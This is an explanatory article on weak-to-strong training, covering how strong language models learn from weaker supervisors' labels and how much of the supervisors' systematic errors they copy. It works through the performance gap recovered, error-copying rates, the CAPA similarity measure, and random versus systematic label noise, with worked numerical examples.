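# How strong AI models copy the systematic errors of weaker supervisors

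## How a weaker model comes to train a stronger one

In weak-to-strong training, a capable machine-learning model (the strong student) learns a task from labels supplied by a less capable model or a person (the weak supervisor). A weak label is the supervisor's answer for one training example, right or wrong. Usually in machine learning, a large model or a well-informed person teaches a smaller model. Researchers study the reverse because people may have to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check.

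Developers already steer chatbots with human judgement, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the kind they rate highly. That works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Somebody still has to judge whether the code does what the user asked and is safe to run. OpenAI expected even expert programmers to struggle with such code, according to its announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023). Some of the raters' verdicts will therefore be wrong, and the model will train on those too.

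Nobody can directly test human supervision on tasks that no human can judge, because no human could score the results. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and used a larger model as the student. The gap between the two models is roughly like the gap between a person and a much more capable system, but the experimenter has the correct answers (the ground truth), hides them from the student, and uses them for scoring afterwards.

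It seemed possible in advance that the student would learn to reproduce the supervisor's labels, mistakes included, since it is trained to match them. But it also seemed possible that the student would be more accurate than its labels, because it already has most of the skill from pretraining (its first, general training on a large body of text) and the labels only have to indicate which task to perform. For example, a model that can write complicated code can presumably tell, to some extent, whether a piece of code meets a request. Burns and colleagues named this second outcome weak-to-strong generalization.

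### The three runs

The experiment required three training runs for each pair of models. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

1. The experimenters fine-tune a small pretrained model (that is, train it further on one task) with ground truth for half of the data. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels the other half. The split matters, because on examples it had already trained on, the small model would look more accurate than it is.
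2. They fine-tune a larger pretrained model on those weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tune the same large model on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the model can do the task when its labels are right.

They repeated this over three families of tasks. One was a set of 22 language classification datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. They converted all of these into yes-or-no problems. For instance, they split a multiple-choice science question into several question-and-answer pairs, each either correct or incorrect. The test sets had equal numbers of yes and no answers, so guessing scores 50%.

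The chess tasks used puzzles from the website Lichess. The model receives the moves played so far and has to produce the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 with its own answers. A further 5,000 were used for evaluation.

The last family was reward modelling, a component of RLHF, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. The "ground truth" here is the rater's choice, so the ceiling measures agreement with raters, who can make mistakes.

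### Performance gap recovered

Accuracy alone is a poor summary of such an experiment. A student at 64% may have gained a lot or almost nothing, depending on where its supervisor stood and how high it could have gone. Burns and colleagues therefore report the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have if every label had been correct.

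In a side experiment on image recognition, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student was a simple classifier on top of a much better vision model that had been pretrained without labels. The student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's answers and 74.9% when trained on ground truth. It therefore gained 7.6 points over its supervisor out of a possible 18.3, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42.

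With a weaker vision model as the student, the ceiling was only 63.7% and the student reached 60.7%. Its gain was smaller and its final accuracy lower, yet its PGR was about 0.58 because there was a smaller gap to recover. Since PGR is a fraction of that gap, two students with different ceilings can rank in opposite orders on PGR and accuracy.

In the main experiments, students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing. On the language tasks, PGR exceeded 20% even with very weak supervisors and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, the task closest to how developers use human feedback, it was usually around 10%. Adding an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions even when they conflict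 with the weak labels, raised the median PGR for the widest gap on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

These figures describe models from 2023 and don't measure current systems, but the procedure has lasted. Researchers in 2026 still define the problem as Burns and colleagues did, and much of their work concerns why the student should beat its supervisor at all, which the 2023 paper only partly answered.

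### Why the best fit is the supervisor itself

The puzzle lies in the training objective. During fine-tuning, an algorithm adjusts the student to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. Take a yes-or-no question to which the supervisor assigns probability *q* of "yes" and the student assigns probability *p*. The standard loss, called cross-entropy, is

$$-\,q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p).$$

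Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives *p* = *q*. The loss is therefore lowest when the student's probability equals the supervisor's, whether or not the supervisor is right. Suppose the right answer is "yes" and the supervisor mistakenly gives it a probability of 0.2. A student that gives it 0.9 has a loss of about 1.86 (with natural logarithms), while one that copies the 0.2 has a loss of about 0.50, so training on this example pushes the student toward the mistake.

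One example doesn't determine what the student learns, since the same student has to handle all the others too. But if the number of weak labels grows without limit, and the student is flexible enough to represent whatever function the supervisor computes, then some setting of the student matches the supervisor on every input, including those the supervisor gets wrong. No other behaviour has a lower loss. With this best fit, the student and supervisor have equal accuracy, so PGR is 0. Burns and colleagues state this limit.

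*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves a version of it for a supervisor and student that are both linear models with *p* coefficients (*p* is now a count, not a probability). The student trains on *m* inputs labelled by the supervisor, and each label gives one equation in *p* unknowns. Once *m* reaches *p*, the equations determine every coefficient, so the student matches the supervisor exactly and the gain is zero. With fewer labels than coefficients, many solutions fit, and the training rule picks the one with the smallest coefficients. That solution preserves only part of the supervisor's, so the student loses some of the supervisor's error and some of what it had right.

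*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of the same limit in real language models. Busbridge and colleagues trained students only on another model's predicted probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), varying the amount of training text from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens. With a moderate amount of text, students larger than their supervisors overtook them at predicting real text. With much more, these students got worse again, until their performance matched the supervisors'. Their explanation is the one given above, that the larger model can represent the smaller one's function and enough examples force it to. They add that this explains why the students end up matching their supervisors, but not why they temporarily overtake them.

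Some developers avoid imitating the weak model directly. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) creates a teacher by applying the difference between a better and a worse helper model to the student's own base model. Direct imitation, according to the paper, would hold the student to a less capable model's behaviour.

### What keeps the student from a perfect fit

If a perfect fit means no gain, then any gain has to come from an imperfect one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) sets out the general form of an inequality, due to Charikar and colleagues in 2024, that expresses this:

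$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{supervisor}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon)$$

Misfit is the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the weak labels, and ε is a remainder. A student with zero misfit is not guaranteed to improve. A large misfit doesn't guarantee improvement by itself either, because the student can disagree with correct labels, in which case ε must also be large. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews another framework, from 2024, in which the student improves when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes.

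Burns and colleagues ran a rough test of what happens when a supervisor's answers are easy to imitate. They added a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's answer, so copying it took no skill. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. The added sentence changed only the difficulty of imitation, since the student was as capable as before and the labels were no less accurate.

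So what makes imitation difficult in the ordinary case? There are four main candidates, and they can act together.

In the linear model above, the student has too few labels to reconstruct the supervisor. Limited training time has a similar effect, since a student whose training stops early may not yet have learned the supervisor's errors. The runs in the 2023 paper were short, between one and five passes through the data, although on some tasks large students began to lose accuracy within the first pass. A student with limited capacity cannot fit every function the supervisor might compute, either because it is too small or because the experimenter has added a penalty that restricts what it can learn.

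Pretraining makes some functions much easier for the student to learn than others, without limiting how closely it can fit the weaker model's labels. A student that already represents the difference between true and false answers to science questions can fit most of those labels by using that difference. To fit the rest, it would have to learn where that particular model goes wrong, and nothing in its pretraining has specially prepared it to do so.

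Pretraining may also help explain why the other limits improve the student. A limit that suppressed right and wrong labels equally would only make the student worse, so a useful limit must suppress the mistakes more. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear model, when the inputs vary equally in all directions, having fewer labels shrinks the supervisor's knowledge and its error by the same proportion, and the student gains nothing. When the data is spread unevenly, the error can shrink more than the knowledge. In a large language model, prior knowledge of the task is a plausible source of the same imbalance.

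Whether a strong model copies its weak supervisor's mistakes depends on whether they are random or systematic. A random error is a wrong label that cannot be predicted from the input. Systematic errors follow a pattern in the input, so a model that can detect the pattern can predict them. Random errors tend to average out over many examples and systematic ones do not, so a supervisor's accuracy is only a partial guide to what its student will learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a theoretical study of how to choose among several weak supervisors, finds that the best choice depends on which parts of each supervisor's error the particular student copies.

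Whether an error counts as systematic depends partly on whether a model can detect its pattern. The students in the 2023 experiment had had little chance to learn how small language models go wrong, so the results may make the method look better than it is. A future model trained on an enormous amount of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues list this among the main differences between their set-up and the problem they care about. OpenAI repeated the warning in its announcement, saying that future models may imitate human errors more easily than the 2023 students imitated a small model's errors.

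## Measuring how much a student copies its supervisor's mistakes

A student's accuracy alone doesn't show how much it copies its supervisor's mistakes, because accuracy also depends on how many of the supervisor's right answers the student keeps. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and a student trained on its labels scores 76.4%. The student may have corrected two thirds of the supervisor's mistakes while giving wrong answers to many questions the supervisor got right. Or it may have kept every right answer and corrected only about a fifth of the mistakes, in which case it copied far more of them.

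Accuracy is even less informative if the experimenter computes it from the supervisor's own labels, because every copied mistake then counts as a success. *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026) gives an example using models that predict where a person is looking. Two students trained on substitute labels had errors of 0.174 and 0.172 when scored on more labels of the same kind, which looked better than the 0.210 of a student trained on the real annotation. The two students' errors rose to 0.303 and 0.325 when they were scored against the real annotation.

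### Separating kept answers from copied mistakes

Let *w* be the supervisor's accuracy. Let *c* be the rate at which the student agrees with the supervisor on inputs the supervisor gets right. The error-copying rate, *e*, is the rate at which the student agrees with the supervisor on inputs the supervisor gets wrong.

On a task with two possible answers, the student is right if it agrees with a right label or disagrees with a wrong one:

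$$\text{student accuracy} = wc + (1-w)(1-e)$$

Student and supervisor agree overall if the student keeps a right answer or repeats a wrong one:

$$\text{agreement} = wc + (1-w)e$$

With *w* = 0.70, *c* = 0.92 and *e* = 0.60, the supervisor gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and the student keeps 644 of those answers. The student repeats 180 of the supervisor's 300 wrong answers and corrects the other 120. Its accuracy is (644 + 120) / 1,000 = 0.764, and its agreement with the supervisor is (644 + 180) / 1,000 = 0.824. If the strong ceiling is 0.90, PGR is 0.064 / 0.20 = 0.32. The student does better than its supervisor because it corrects 120 answers and gets wrong only 56 that the supervisor got right, but it still copies most of the supervisor's mistakes.

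Other combinations of *c* and *e* give the same accuracy and the same PGR:

| Right answers kept (*c*) | Mistakes copied (*e*) | Student accuracy | PGR | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.764 | 0.32 | 0.656 |
| 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.764 | 0.32 | 0.824 |
| 1.00 | 0.787 | 0.764 | 0.32 | 0.936 |

Agreement tells these students apart. Subtracting the first formula from the second and rearranging gives

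$$e = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{student accuracy}}{2(1-w)}$$

so three overall figures are enough to calculate the error-copying rate on a two-answer task, without access to the individual answers. Agreement is higher than the student's accuracy exactly when the student copies more than half of the mistakes.

The accuracy formula fails when there are more than two possible answers. In chess, for example, the student may reject the supervisor's bad move and play a different bad move. If the student corrects 75 of the 300 mistakes in the example, repeats 180 and makes its own mistake on the other 45, its accuracy falls to 0.719 while agreement stays at 0.824. The agreement formula still holds, but the shortcut for calculating *e* does not, so the experimenter has to compare the student's answers with the supervisor's one by one.

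### Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy

In their 2023 experiments, Burns and colleagues measured how often students agreed with their supervisors. Under plain fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high on the language tasks, chess and reward modelling, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that the students were imitating some of the supervisor's errors.

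The reasoning is simple. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor only where the supervisor was right, so agreement would equal *w*. Any agreement above *w* has to come from shared mistakes. This gives a minimum for the error-copying rate, whatever the number of possible answers:

$$e \ge \frac{\text{agreement} - w}{1-w}$$

In the example, the minimum is 0.124 / 0.30, or about 0.41. The actual rate is higher, at 0.60, because the student also disagrees with some of the supervisor's right answers, which lowers agreement.

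Burns and colleagues also measured agreement on only the inputs where the supervisor was wrong, which is the error-copying rate. Larger students had lower rates than smaller ones, though the interpretation of this result is disputed. The auxiliary confidence loss lowered agreement mainly by making students repeat fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few settings, it brought agreement below the student's own accuracy, which on a two-answer task means that the student copied fewer than half of the supervisor's errors.

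### Shared mistakes without copying

A student copies a mistake only if it got the mistake from its supervisor. The two models can also make the same mistake independently, because a question is hard or its wording is misleading. On a two-answer task, whenever both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

When a question has more than two options, two models can give different wrong answers, but they often give the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

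Some of those models are related. Two Llama models, one of them built on a close relative of the other, agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But Kim and colleagues also found near-perfect agreement between a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. Such comparisons can't rule out some hidden copying, though copying seems unlikely to explain a pattern found in nearly every pair. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question in its benchmark, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

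Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. If the key is wrong on 30 of the 1,000 questions in the example, and both models answer those 30 correctly, the experimenter will wrongly count them as supervisor errors that the student copied. These 30 would make up a tenth of the supervisor's apparent errors.

### Comparison with a student trained on ground truth

The natural control is the strong-ceiling run, in which the same pretrained model is trained on ground truth. This model was not trained on the weak labels, so if it gives the same wrong answers as the supervisor, they must have another cause. Let *e*₀ be the share of the supervisor's mistakes that it repeats. Subtracting this from the student's share, *e*, gives the amount of copying that training on weak labels added, *e* − *e*₀.

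Even when the individual answers aren't available, the ceiling limits how large *e*₀ can be. In the example, the ground-truth-trained model is wrong on 100 questions and the supervisor on 300, so the model can repeat at most a third of the supervisor's mistakes. The student repeated 60%, so the excess is at least about 27 percentage points.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) published figures in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that let us estimate the control for real models. They paired each of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion) and trained the 12 pairs on 15 of the two-answer language tasks from the 2023 experiment. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the students trained on their labels 82.5%, and the same models trained on ground truth 86.3%. At least one of the supervisor and the ground-truth-trained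 model was right on 89.2% of test inputs. These averages determine the shares in the third column below, and the last column shows the student accuracies that Goel and colleagues report.

| Supervisor | Model trained on ground truth | Share of test inputs | Accuracy of student trained on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| Right | Wrong | 2.9% | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.0% | 71.9% |
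| Wrong | Wrong | 10.8% | 12.2% |

The supervisors were wrong on 20.8% of inputs, and on 10.8% of inputs both they and the stronger models trained on ground truth were wrong. So *e*₀ is about 52%, which means the stronger models made more than half of the supervisors' mistakes without seeing any weak labels. The students trained on weak labels repeated about 59% of the supervisors' mistakes, an excess of only 7 points.

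This estimate is rough because the student accuracies weight each task equally, regardless of how many inputs fall in each row. Combining them gives an overall accuracy of 83.9%, compared with the reported 82.5%. If the whole discrepancy came from inputs the supervisor got wrong, the students would have repeated about 66% of its mistakes and the excess would be 14 points. Goel and colleagues also trained their students with the confidence loss, which reduces copying, so plain fine-tuning would probably have given a larger excess.

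Still, the models trained on ground truth agreed with the supervisors on 87.1% of inputs (76.3% plus 10.8%), well above the supervisors' accuracy of 79.2%. Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy means that the two models share some mistakes, but in these experiments a model could exceed that accuracy without copying. The 2023 finding is therefore good evidence of copying only to the extent that the students agreed with their supervisors more than the ceiling models did.

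Comparing the overall rates, averaged over several runs, avoids distortions that affect the third and fourth rows. The third row covers mistakes that the ground-truth-trained model avoided, and the students repeated 28% of them. But Goel and colleagues found that training on a different random half of the ground-truth data changes about 10% of a model's predictions, so a second ground-truth run would also fail on some of these inputs. The fourth row has the opposite problem, since a second run would get some of its inputs right by chance.

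The measured rate of copying also depends on the inputs used. The students repeated about 44% of the avoidable mistakes on examples whose weak labels they had trained on, against 28% on new inputs. Part of the higher rate may be due to memorization, in which a model fits the labels of particular examples without learning a rule that covers them. The rate on new inputs is the better measure of how the student will behave in use.

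A positive excess doesn't show that the student learned a pattern in the supervisor's errors, either. Bad labels can make a student less accurate in general, and on a two-answer task, any extra mistake on an input the supervisor got wrong counts as copied. To check for this, one could train another student on ground-truth labels, with as many flipped at random as the supervisor got wrong. If that student repeats the supervisor's mistakes just as often, the excess comes from a general loss of accuracy.

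All these rates require some ground truth. The student's agreement with its supervisor can be measured without it, but agreement alone doesn't show whether the student improved. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves this for linear students with an example in which the inputs, weak labels and trained students are identical, and only the unseen correct answers differ. The student is better than its supervisor under one set of correct answers and worse under the other.

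### Related measurements from 2026

*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) reports something close to an error-copying rate. A large language model marked names in text, and a smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa, learned from its labels. Of the names the smaller model missed, 79% were in places where the larger model had also made an error. The share was 81% for names marked with the wrong boundaries, 63% for invented names and 55% for names put in the wrong category.

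These percentages are shares of the student's errors, whereas *e* is a share of the supervisor's. In the worked example, 180 of the student's 236 mistakes are also the supervisor's, so the corresponding figure would be 76%, although *e* is 60%. A student that makes few mistakes of its own could share a very high percentage of its errors with the supervisor and still have a low error-copying rate. The percentages also include names so hard that XLM-RoBERTa would have missed them regardless of which labels it had learned from.

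Planting a specific error makes the baseline less of a problem, because a model is unlikely to arrive at an unusual wrong rule by itself. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama, Phi and Qwen models on solutions that followed a chosen misconception. When the examples gave the wrong answers without the worked steps, the models did not learn the misconception reliably, scoring below 30% on reproducing it even after as many as 1,600 examples.

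### A similarity score that adjusts for accuracy

Comparing agreement across many pairs of models brings in a different problem, because accurate models agree more often simply by being right. On a two-answer task, two unrelated models with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of inputs, while two with 50% accuracy agree on half. Geirhos and colleagues dealt with this in 2020 through a measure called error consistency, which they developed to compare image classifiers with people:

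$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Here "agreement" means that the student and supervisor are both right or both wrong, and expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. In the worked example, expected agreement is 0.70 × 0.764 + 0.30 × 0.236, or about 0.606. Observed agreement is 0.824, so κ is about 0.55.

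Goel and colleagues changed the measure in two ways. Different wrong answers count as disagreement, and the calculation uses the models' probabilities as well as their top choices. They call the result Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). For *N* questions, where question *x* has *K*ₓ options and the two models give option *o* the probabilities *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*), the two parts are

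$$A_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

$$A_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\frac{1}{K_x-1}$$

and CAPA is (*A*obs − *A*exp) / (1 − *A*exp). The barred terms are the average probabilities that each model gives to the correct option. *A*obs is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers at random according to its own probabilities. *A*exp is the same quantity for independent models that spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means no more agreement than their accuracies would produce, and higher scores mean more similar mistakes.

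Their small example has two questions with two options each. On the two questions, one model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct only on the first question. Both models choose the first option on both questions, so error consistency is at its maximum of 1. CAPA is only 0.21, because the second model is much less sure of its choices.

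Because CAPA is calculated from probabilities, it can be 0 even when two models have identical outputs. For example, if both models give the right answer a probability of 0.9 on every two-option question, *A*obs and *A*exp are both 0.82, so CAPA is 0. The score is therefore a poor test of whether a student has reproduced its supervisor's probabilities, and is better suited to comparing many pairs of models.

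CAPA also doesn't remove the effect of shared difficulty. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that error consistency between a model and people is a rescaled covariance between the model's correctness and human accuracy on each item, so it measures whether the model tends to fail on the items people find hard. On two-answer tasks, CAPA without the probabilities reduces to error consistency and has the same limitation. CAPA corrects for how often the models are wrong, but finding out why they are wrong on the same items still requires a comparison with a student trained on ground truth. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that pairs of models with equal agreement scores can have very different error correlations when the models approve items at different rates.

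### Similarity before training and the gain from it

Goel and colleagues tested whether they could predict the benefit of weak-to-strong training in advance. They measured CAPA between the supervisor and the student before the student saw any weak labels, then compared it with the student's gain in accuracy across all 180 runs. They measured this gain from the student's own starting accuracy, which averaged 75.1%, so it differs from PGR. The average gain was 7.4 points, of which only 3.3 were above the supervisor's accuracy.

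The student gained less when the two models were more similar, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects the gap in accuracy, because a supervisor that is much more accurate than the untrained student will differ from it more and also have more to teach it. When Goel and colleagues controlled for this gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which means similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation in gains.

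Even this evidence may be weaker than it looks. Similarity varied mostly between tasks and hardly at all between model pairs on the same task, so the 180 runs are closer to 15 independent observations. Goel and colleagues also left out three weaker supervisors after some of their students lost accuracy. They note that their result is only a correlation. To show that similarity causes smaller gains, somebody would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

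Their proposed explanation is that a supervisor and student with different strengths can learn more from each other. The second row of the earlier table supports this: where the supervisor was right and the ground-truth-trained model was wrong, students trained on weak labels were right 42% of the time, compared with 12% where both were wrong. Some imitation of the supervisor is therefore useful, and minimizing agreement would be a mistake. The "strong ceiling" also isn't a true maximum, since a student that got right everything either model got right would have scored 89.2%, about 3 points higher.

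### More capable models make more similar mistakes

In a separate analysis, Goel and colleagues divided 130 public models into five groups by accuracy and calculated CAPA between models from different developers within each group. On two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The trend was steeper among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for that fine-tuning.

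Question difficulty probably explains little of the trend for better models to be more alike. Better models fail mainly on the hardest questions, which could make them look similar, so Goel and colleagues sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was roughly constant across levels of difficulty, rising slightly on the hardest questions. Kim and colleagues independently found that more accurate pairs of models shared more wrong answers, even after they accounted for developer, and for size and architecture where those were known.

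Neither study shows that more capable students copy more. Both mainly compare models that did not learn from each other. Goel and colleagues also matched models of similar accuracy, whereas a weak supervisor and its strong student differ widely in accuracy by design. But if the trend extends to supervisor-student pairs, *e*₀ will rise as models improve. A newer student could then have a higher raw error-copying rate entirely because of mistakes it would have made anyway.

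## Random errors average out and systematic errors do not

Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions and flips each label with probability *r*, whatever the question. For some kind of question, let *t* be the chance that the true answer is "yes". A "yes" label appears if the true answer is "yes" and the supervisor leaves it alone, or if the true answer is "no" and the supervisor flips it:

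$$P(\text{label is yes}) = t(1-r) + (1-t)r = r + (1-2r)\,t$$

If *t* is one half, the share of "yes" labels is also one half. As long as *r* is below one half, that share rises with *t*, so the most common label still matches the most common true answer. With *r* = 0.2, for example, questions whose answer is always "yes" get 80% "yes" labels, and questions whose answer is always "no" get 20%.

The training loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the label frequencies, so the best-fitting student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 on the questions whose correct answer is always "yes". That probability is too low, but the student still answers all of them correctly, even though a fifth of their labels were wrong.

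The student needs enough labels that the majority is likely to be correct. Suppose a kind of question always has the same answer and *r* is 0.2. If the student sees only one label, it learns the wrong answer 20% of the time. The majority of five labels is wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 0.04%. With *r* = 0.4, the majority of 25 labels is still wrong 15% of the time, and it takes about 280 labels to reduce that to 0.04%.

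With more possible answers, the supervisor can be wrong far more often. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved that certain neural networks eventually reach the best possible accuracy if the wrong labels are spread evenly and the error rate is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of possible answers. For ten answers the limit is 90%, because above that rate each wrong answer is more common than the right one.

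### Two supervisors with the same accuracy

Suppose two people each label 1,000 yes-or-no science questions, 200 of them about chemistry, and both are 80% accurate. The first gets 200 questions wrong at random, about 40 of them in chemistry. The second mixes up the yes and no buttons for all the chemistry questions, so they get all 200 of those wrong and the rest right.

Suppose the student already knows the right answers from pretraining. What it learns from the labels is whether to give its own answer or the opposite one, and it can learn this separately for each kind of question that it can recognize. These are its scores on new questions:

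| Supervisor's errors | Student that recognizes chemistry | Student that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 100% |
| All chemistry questions | 80% | 100% |

With the first supervisor, about 80% of the labels match the student's own answers, both in chemistry and in other subjects, so the student gives its own answer throughout. With the second, every chemistry label is the opposite of the student's own answer. A student that can identify chemistry questions learns to reverse its answers to them, and more labels of the same kind would only reinforce the mistake. But if the student cannot tell chemistry from the rest, it learns from all the questions as one pool, where 800 of 1,000 labels match its own answers, so it answers every question correctly.

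The second supervisor's errors are therefore systematic for one student and random for the other. This matters especially when the supervisor is a model. A model normally gives the same answer to the same input, so repeating an input doesn't average out its errors. They can only average out over different inputs that the student treats alike.

A less accurate supervisor can train a better student. A supervisor that is right 60% of the time, with random errors, can in principle train a perfect student, while one that is right 90% of the time, with systematic errors, may train a student that is no more than 90% accurate.

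### When the error rate varies but stays below one half

In this simple model, a pattern in the supervisor's errors isn't enough to make the student copy them. Suppose a third supervisor is wrong on 40% of the chemistry questions and 15% of the others, which again makes 200 mistakes in 1,000. Most of its labels are still right, even in chemistry, so a student that learns the majority answer for each subject still scores 100%.

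Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved the general result that the best classifier stays the same however the flip rate varies between inputs, as long as the rate is below one half at every input and doesn't depend on the true label. They also proved that the student's excess error on the true labels is at most its excess error on the noisy labels divided by 1 − 2*r*, where *r* is now the highest flip rate at any input. If *r* is 0.45, the excess error on the true labels can be up to ten times as large as on the noisy ones.

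The proof assumes that the student can represent any rule. A more limited student may have to give up accuracy on some inputs to do well on others. Noise affects this tradeoff because inputs with high flip rates count for less in the noisy training data than in clean data.

The result can also fail when the supervisor is more likely to mislabel one answer than the other. Suppose the true answer is "yes" for 60% of a group of questions that the student can't tell apart. If the supervisor flips 30% of the "yes" labels and none of the "no" labels, only 42% of the labels are "yes". The majority label is then "no", even though both flip rates are well below 50%.

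In this more general case, the student may have no way to tell from the labels what the true answer is. If 40% of the labels in some group are "yes", the true answer could always be "yes", with the supervisor wrong 60% of the time, or always "no", with the supervisor wrong 40% of the time. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) shows that an error proportional to the average noise rate can remain however many noisy labels there are, and that removing it takes some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

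A pretrained student has prior knowledge as well as the labels, which may be enough to tell such cases apart. But that knowledge can be wrong too. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) studies a mathematical model in which both the student's earlier training data and the weak labels are biased. In this model, mixing the two doesn't in general lead to the right function, even with unlimited data, because there is no reason for the biases to cancel.

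### Tests that hold label accuracy fixed

Burns and colleagues tested this idea in 2023, in a setting where they could decide in advance whether the student was able to imitate its supervisor. They recorded the internal features that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family computed for each question in SciQ, a dataset of science questions, and trained linear classifiers on those features. The supervisor could use only the first *k* features, while the student could use those and more, so the student could in principle reproduce all of the supervisor's answers. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples with correct labels and then labelled another 13,000 for the students.

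The students did not improve substantially on their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right, which suggests that they copied mistakes. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because training used a finite number of examples and a light penalty on large coefficients.

For comparison, the researchers randomly flipped some of the correct labels until their accuracy matched that of the earlier supervisors. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels.

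They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. A student with access to all the features removed the random errors but still made about as many errors as the supervisor had made before the flips.

This last result shows that a good PGR can be misleading. Suppose the 300-feature supervisor is 75% accurate, and randomly flipping 20% of its labels lowers their accuracy to 65%. If the strong ceiling is 85%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.5 relative to the labels it trained on. The student may have done this without correcting any of the supervisor's own mistakes.

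In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole models on the language tasks, using six sets of labels. The first came from a real weak model. They made the other five by flipping correct labels until each set had as many errors as the weak model had made:

- labels flipped at random
- labels flipped on the longest prompts
- labels flipped on the shortest prompts
- labels flipped where the strong model trained on ground truth was least sure
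- labels flipped where that model was most confidently right

The students' final PGR varied widely, although the six sets were equally accurate. Random errors were among those from which students generalized well.

In the two length-based sets, as in the chemistry batch, the labels are always wrong for a kind of input that a model can recognize. Students did pick up the long-prompt pattern much faster than they picked up a real weak model's errors. The last two sets test how the errors relate to the student's existing knowledge. When the student is unsure, it has little knowledge to set against a wrong label, but when it is confidently right, the label contradicts something it has learned well.

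A real weak model's errors don't exactly match any one of the five artificial types. Burns and colleagues warned against choosing a type of error just because students recover from it, since human supervisors' errors are the ones that ultimately matter.

### Why adding noise or dropping hard questions doesn't fix it

According to the formula, adding random errors to the labels shouldn't cancel the systematic ones. If all the chemistry labels are wrong and the experimenter flips 20% of them at random, 80% are still wrong, so the majority is still wrong. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, the students matched the labels less well, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. A loss function that other researchers had designed to tolerate noisy labels also did no better than the ordinary one.

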